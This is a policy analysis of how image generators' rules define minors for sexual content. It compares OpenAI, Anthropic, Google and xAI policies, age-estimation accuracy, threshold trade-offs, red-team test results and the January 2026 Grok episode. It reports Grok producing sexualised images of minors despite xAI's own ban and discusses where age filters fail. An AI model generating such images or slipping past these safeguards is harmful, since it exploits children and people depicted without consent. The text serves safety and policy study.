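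Jessica Seitz, who runs the Missouri Network Against Child Abuse, told Hayes that state protections could disappear if the Supreme Court took up *Anderegg* and agreed with the Seventh Circuit. Some possession charges would be at risk, because the First Amendment also binds the states. But a ruling limited to the facts of *Anderegg* would still let states punish people who make or share obscene images or who possess images of real, identifiable children. Such a ruling would hurt the singer more than the former child actor or the survivor, because prosecutors who find her image in someone's home may have only obscenity law to rely on.

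## How image generators' rules can define a minor

Unlike a prosecutor, a company that runs an image generator can block pictures that the law allows, can act before a picture exists, and doesn't have to convince a jury. The First Amendment restricts what American governments can ban, but it doesn't require a private company to produce anything. A developer could therefore deal with the singer's case in one sentence, by refusing sexual images of anyone who is, or looks, under 18. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, have no such sentence in their published rules.

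### What the developers prohibit

The wording differs more than one might expect for a subject on which every company wants to look strict.

| Developer | Wording about minors | Wording about real people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "sexualisation of anyone under 18" | No "non-consensual intimate content" |
| Anthropic | No sexualising of minors, "including in fictional settings" | No "non-consensual intimate imagery" |
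| Google | No content that "relates to child sexual abuse or exploitation" | No content that "facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery" |
| SpaceXSI (xAI) | No "sexualizing or exploiting children" | No "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November and also ban CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most explicit definition of a minor of the four, "any individual under the age of 18 years old, regardless of jurisdiction", so a user can't appeal to a lower age of consent where they live. This definition matters mainly for text because, according to Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers*, its assistant, Claude, does not produce photorealistic images or video.

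The bans in Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* refer to children without giving an age in the same clause. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, now publishes its rules under the SpaceXSI name. Google's *Update to the Inappropriate Content* (2025) gives an age, but it applies to advertisers, not to Google's image generators. It bans advertising content that sexualises "anyone under 18", whether real, fictional, cartoon or AI-generated.

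OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules don't mention apparent age, de-aging or age regression. "Anyone under 18" most naturally refers to actual age, and the singer is 34. But a fictional character has no date of birth, so a ban that covers fiction has to depend on how old the character looks or is supposed to be. The same is true of OpenAI's ban on entirely AI-generated CSAM. Both companies therefore already rely on more than one kind of age without explaining how those kinds relate.

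Moderators at either company would almost certainly refuse the singer's image as non-consensual intimate imagery, but the reason for refusal affects what happens to the user. OpenAI reports apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. If a moderator classes the image as a deepfake of an adult, the user may lose the account without anyone telling NCMEC that the user wanted a sexual picture of a child.

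### Why one kind of age is not enough

If a company considers only actual age, it will allow the images of the singer, the former child actor and Olivia, because all three are now adults. A child who never existed has no actual age to check. Of the first five cases, the rule protects only the celebrity who is still a child, and only if someone at the company knows who she is.

Apparent age works much better for these cases, because the figure looks like a child in all five. But a rule based on it wrongly stops a 25-year-old woman who could pass for 17 from making a sexual picture of herself. It also fails to protect a sixteen-year-old who looks 20, or a famous fifteen-year-old whom software has made to look 25.

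Rules can't rely on stated age alone, because many requests don't state an age and users can lie. Whether the figure is fictional is no better as a test. Exempting fiction would allow sexual images of wholly synthetic children, while covering it would still leave moderators to decide how old a character is.

A generator's rules can also use the person's age in the source photograph. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a rule, in place when the company launched an image generator in March 2025, that barred users from editing uploaded photographs of children. This rule would have stopped someone who uploaded a film still of the former child actor at eight, but it did not apply to a concert photograph of the singer. It therefore separates cases 1 and 2 in much the same way as US federal law. The rule is most useful when nobody knows who is in the picture, because an uploaded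 photograph of a child is good evidence that the person is still a child.

OpenAI used actual age in another rule at the same launch. It tried to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors but allowed images of adult public figures unless they opted out. That rule would have allowed images of a 34-year-old singer, and only the separate ban on erotic content would have prohibited a sexual image of her.

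### A combined rule

A developer can avoid most of these gaps by refusing sexual content of anyone whose actual, apparent or stated age is under 18, even if the other two ages are adult.

| Case | Actual age under 18? | Apparent age under 18? | Stated age under 18? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adult celebrity shown as a child | No | Yes | Perhaps | Refuse |
| 2. Former child actor shown at the age of the old films | No | Yes | Perhaps | Refuse |
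| 3. Adult survivor shown as the child in the abuse images | No | Yes | Perhaps | Refuse |
| 4. Celebrity who is still a child | Yes | Yes | Yes, if truthful | Refuse, even if software makes her look older |
| 5. Wholly synthetic child | No such person | Yes | Perhaps | Refuse |
| 6. Real adult who looks young | No | Uncertain | Only if the user gives a false age | Refuse if viewers would think she is under 18, or if the user says she is |
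| Comparison: the singer shown at 30 | No | No | No | Allow, unless another rule applies |

The combined rule doesn't cover the last row, an ordinary sexual deepfake of the singer, because the image doesn't depict a minor. A developer therefore needs a separate rule about consent.

This rule most obviously disadvantages the young-looking adult in case 6. A film producer can look at her passport, but the rule gives it no weight. An exception for people who prove their age would also allow a picture of the singer as a ten-year-old, because the singer could prove her age too. A developer could try to limit the exception to people who naturally look young, but it would then have to decide how much of a woman's youthful appearance comes from her own face and how much from the generator, which is difficult when the generator made the whole picture.

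Actual age is also hard to establish. A company may recognise a famous fifteen-year-old, but to identify an unknown one it would have to search for her face in a database, which would intrude on many people's privacy. It will usually have to estimate her age from the uploaded photograph instead, so the rule will miss some children who look like adults.

A developer that applies the combined rule will also refuse to illustrate some scenes from serious films in which an adult plays a teenager. Software may misread ages too, for example by treating a request that mentions that a singer first performed at twelve as a request for a picture of her at twelve.

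These harms are fairly small if someone only misses out on a picture, but much larger if the company also reports them for a serious crime. OpenAI states in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that it bans any user who tries to generate CSAM and reports them to NCMEC. Human experts review some of the cases that its software flags. A sensible developer would refuse doubtful pictures readily but want stronger evidence before reporting anybody. A request for the singer as a ten-year-old would justify both a refusal and a report, whereas a request for a woman who might be 17 or 22 would often justify only a refusal.

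### Defining apparent age without circularity

A definition of apparent age can easily become circular. If a figure "looks like a child" when viewers say it does, and viewers are supposed to say so when it looks like a child, the definition gives them no way to decide.

To define apparent age without circularity, a developer could ask viewers about actual age, meaning the time since a person was born. The developer could show a picture, without its caption, to a large group of ordinary adults and ask each of them to guess how old the person would be if this were a photograph of a real person. The picture's apparent age is the median guess. Viewers can make these guesses without relying on the idea of apparent age because they have spent their lives meeting people and learning their ages.

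The developer can also test whether the viewers tend to guess too high or too low by first showing them photographs of people whose ages are on record. This matters because viewers may be better at judging age in faces like those they see every day.

The spread of viewers' guesses is useful too. Two figures could both have a median guess of 19, but nearly everyone might guess between 18 and 20 for the first, while a third of viewers might guess 15 for the second. A cautious developer could refuse the second picture even though its apparent age is over 18. Data alone can't settle what share of guesses under 18 should trigger a refusal, because that depends on which mistakes the developer is willing to tolerate.

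Under this definition, if software estimates that a 25-year-old woman is 16 and most viewers would guess the same, the estimate is correct because it matches her apparent age. Tests that compare estimates only with people's dates of birth will count it as an error.

### How accurately software estimates age

Companies cannot ask a panel of viewers about every picture, so developers use software to estimate apparent age. OpenAI has published results for two such systems, which sort pictures into categories rather than giving an age in years.

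For the earlier one, OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that the software correctly identified 1,555 of 1,589 realistic pictures of children and wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 realistic pictures of adults. Its error rate was between 2% and 3% in both groups. It was much less reliable for cartoons and sketches of children, which OpenAI wanted to allow if they were not sexual. The software flagged 323 of 1,050 of these as realistic children.

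OpenAI tuned the 2025 version to label borderline cases as children. In a new test, it recognised 97% of the realistic children but only 77.6% of the realistic adults. The two tests used different pictures, so the tuning may not explain the whole difference, but the result still gives some idea of how many adults cautious labelling can miss. OpenAI warned that the software might mistake younger-looking adults for children.

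Those averages probably make the software look better than it is on the hardest cases, because a test with many easy pictures, such as six-year-olds and women of 50, will produce a good score. *Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors* (2025) notes that separating children, adolescents and adults is especially difficult around the ages that matter most in law. It adds that several widely used face datasets contain too few children and adolescents, which makes software trained on them less accurate for young people. Unusual poses, bad lighting and partly hidden faces also cause errors.

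The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that estimates age from photographs of faces. In 2014 it found that most of the programs were more accurate for adults aged 18 to 55 than for other age groups. They also tended to overestimate the ages of South Americans and underestimate those of Asians. Those programs are now old, and the results came from one set of photographs. But in 2024 OpenAI acknowledged that such software may systematically underestimate the ages of some racial groups. Women in those groups would then face more wrongful refusals. An overestimate is more dangerous, because the software may treat a child as an adult.

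NIST's tests don't show whether age-estimation software is as accurate for generated faces, because they used photographs of real people, whose actual ages can be compared with the estimates. A generated person has no actual age, so a fair test would have to use viewers' judgements of how old the person looks. OpenAI's tests don't settle the question either, because the company doesn't state whether any of its realistic pictures came from a generator. Software trained on photographs might do badly with a de-aged face that combines a child's proportions with an adult's skin or bone structure.

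### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers, which do not describe any real product, makes the effect of errors near the line easier to see. Suppose that software estimates apparent age with errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with a standard deviation of four years. About two-thirds of its estimates are then within four years of the right answer.

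A company that refuses sexual pictures only when the estimated age is below 18 would allow nearly a third of those in which the figure looks 16. For such a figure, an estimate of 18 is two years too high, or half a standard deviation, and estimates are too high by at least that much about 31% of the time.

The generator could instead refuse whenever the estimate is below 25, as a shop might ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. The software would then have to overestimate the same figure's age by nine years to let it through, which happens about 1% of the time.

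| Apparent age of the figure | Refused if estimate is below 18 | Refused if estimate is below 21 | Refused if estimate is below 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 99.7% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 69% | 89% | 99% |
| 22 | 16% | 40% | 77% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 11% |

With a cut-off of 25, the company would refuse 77% of pictures of figures who look 22 and 11% of those who look 30. A cut-off of 21 would refuse fewer pictures of figures who look adult, but would allow about one in ten of those in which the figure looks 16. Raising the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while better software would reduce both.

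This trade-off matters less for de-aged celebrities than for young-looking adults. Few of the realistic abuse images that the Internet Watch Foundation studied on one forum showed figures who looked close to 18. If the singer looks ten, even the lowest cut-off in the example blocks the picture 98% of the time, although a 2% failure rate would still be alarming for a service that handles millions of requests.

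### Limits that avoid the question of age

A developer can make age matter less by refusing all sexual images of real people. It then doesn't need to judge whether the singer looks ten, 17 or 30, and it also refuses sexual deepfakes that show her as an adult. SpaceXSI comes close to this with its ban on altering a real person's likeness "to depict them in an intimate or sexual context". A full ban prevents adults from generating sexual pictures of themselves, including those who sell such pictures for a living, but the developer no longer has to work out whether a claim of consent is genuine.

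This limit doesn't cover wholly synthetic children, and it depends on recognizing that the image depicts a real person. That is easy when a user uploads a photograph or names the singer, but harder when the finished picture shows a very young child who only faintly resembles her. The developer therefore still needs a rule about apparent age.

Anthropic goes further and bans sexually explicit content altogether. Such a ban gives all six cases the same answer if the picture is explicit, but it also blocks lawful erotica about invented adults. Not every sexual picture of a child is explicit, and when a picture isn't, the decision still depends on age. A photograph of a woman of 30 in a bikini is usually unremarkable, whereas a picture that poses a ten-year-old in the same way may sexualise her.

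### Grok in January 2026

A well-worded rule is not enough to stop an image generator from producing sexualised images of minors. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people, including minors, when users of the social network X asked for them. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) describes published images of minors in minimal clothing, in apparent violation of xAI's own ban on sexualising children. A clearer definition of a minor would not have helped much, since that ban was already in place.

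The French government accused Grok of generating "clearly illegal" content without people's consent. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*. California's attorney general announced another investigation two days later, according to a risk assessment by Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families. Officials suspected breaches of the law, but neither an accusation nor a new investigation establishes one.

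xAI first restricted the image feature on X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that people could still use it without a subscription in the separate Grok app. A subscription requirement reduces the number of users and may make them easier to trace, but it does nothing to define what they may create.

Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that in mid-January the company then announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". The restriction applied to both adults and children, so nobody had to estimate an age. It would also have covered an edited photograph of the singer, whatever age the user wanted her to look.

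X also changed its terms. Open Terms Archive, which tracks such changes, counted seven new uses of the phrase "content harmful to children" and observed that most of the changes it examined concerned children's protection and their exposure to sensitive content. Keeping children from seeing harmful pictures is a different task from preventing pictures that sexualise them, and it does not protect an adult who is shown as a child.

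### Testing whether safeguards work

Developers can place checks at several points, and each gives evidence about a different age. A check on the user's request can find a stated age, a check on an uploaded photograph can assess the age of the person shown, and a check on the finished picture can assess apparent age. None of them reveals actual age unless somebody already knows who the person is. For the singer, the check on the finished picture matters most, because her concert photographs show an adult and the request may not mention an age.

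OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes checks at all three points. The company tested them with requests designed to produce prohibited images. In the sexual category, 0.52% of requests to one of its two new models led to a prohibited image that the safeguards would not have stopped, compared with 2.07% for the previous version. These percentages fit a test of 193 requests, with one failure for the new model and four for the old one. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference.

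These results don't show how well the safeguards protect children or de-aged adults, because OpenAI gives no separate figure for either. It counts "compromising depictions of real people" in a different category, where the failure rate for the same model was 1.64%. The singer's image could reasonably fall into either category, or into the additional evaluations about minors that OpenAI mentions but does not report.

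Extra checks also cause more wrongful refusals. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of erotic requests from human testers, letting the chatbot itself refuse requests raised the rate of safe results from 97.1% to 97.9%, but lowered the share of permissible requests handled properly from 91.2% to 88.4%.

Asking a generator for the prohibited picture would be the most direct test, but a tester who obtained one might commit a crime. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that US law makes it illegal to test models with CSAM, "even simulated", and it has supported a New York bill that would protect companies doing this kind of work responsibly. A developer can lawfully test age-estimation software on ordinary photographs and a sexual-content filter on pictures of adults, but good results on both don't prove that the whole system will refuse to generate a sexual picture of a child.

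The UK has the same difficulty, because a tester who got past a model's safeguards would have made a pseudo-photograph of a child. The government plans to let authorised bodies test models. Independent results would be valuable because almost all the figures above come from OpenAI's tests of its own products. Outsiders can't simply run their own tests, since OpenAI's rules prohibit "unsolicited safety testing". Authorised testers could examine de-aged adults as a separate category and report how often each safeguard fails. The authorisation would need strict limits on who may test and what happens to any image they produce.

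### Models that people run themselves

Developers can't enforce their rules on models that people run privately. When someone uses a generator on a company's website, the company can check the request, block the picture and close the account. But if someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, no company sees what they ask for or what they make, though the terms of use may still forbid sexual images of children.

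This is a serious limit in cases of de-aged celebrities, because so many models of particular people are available to download. OpenAI's definition of a minor, however careful, has no effect on someone who runs one of those models at home.

A developer that plans to release a model for download has to act beforehand. It can remove abuse images from the training data, as OpenAI says it does for its own models, so that the model doesn't learn to produce such material. It can also decide not to release a model that makes sexual images of children too easily. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* finds that in Germany, a model's intended purpose and the moderation around it can affect whether the individuals responsible for it are criminally liable for what users make. But a developer can't recall every copy of a model after release, and other people can train those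 copies further on images it deliberately left out.
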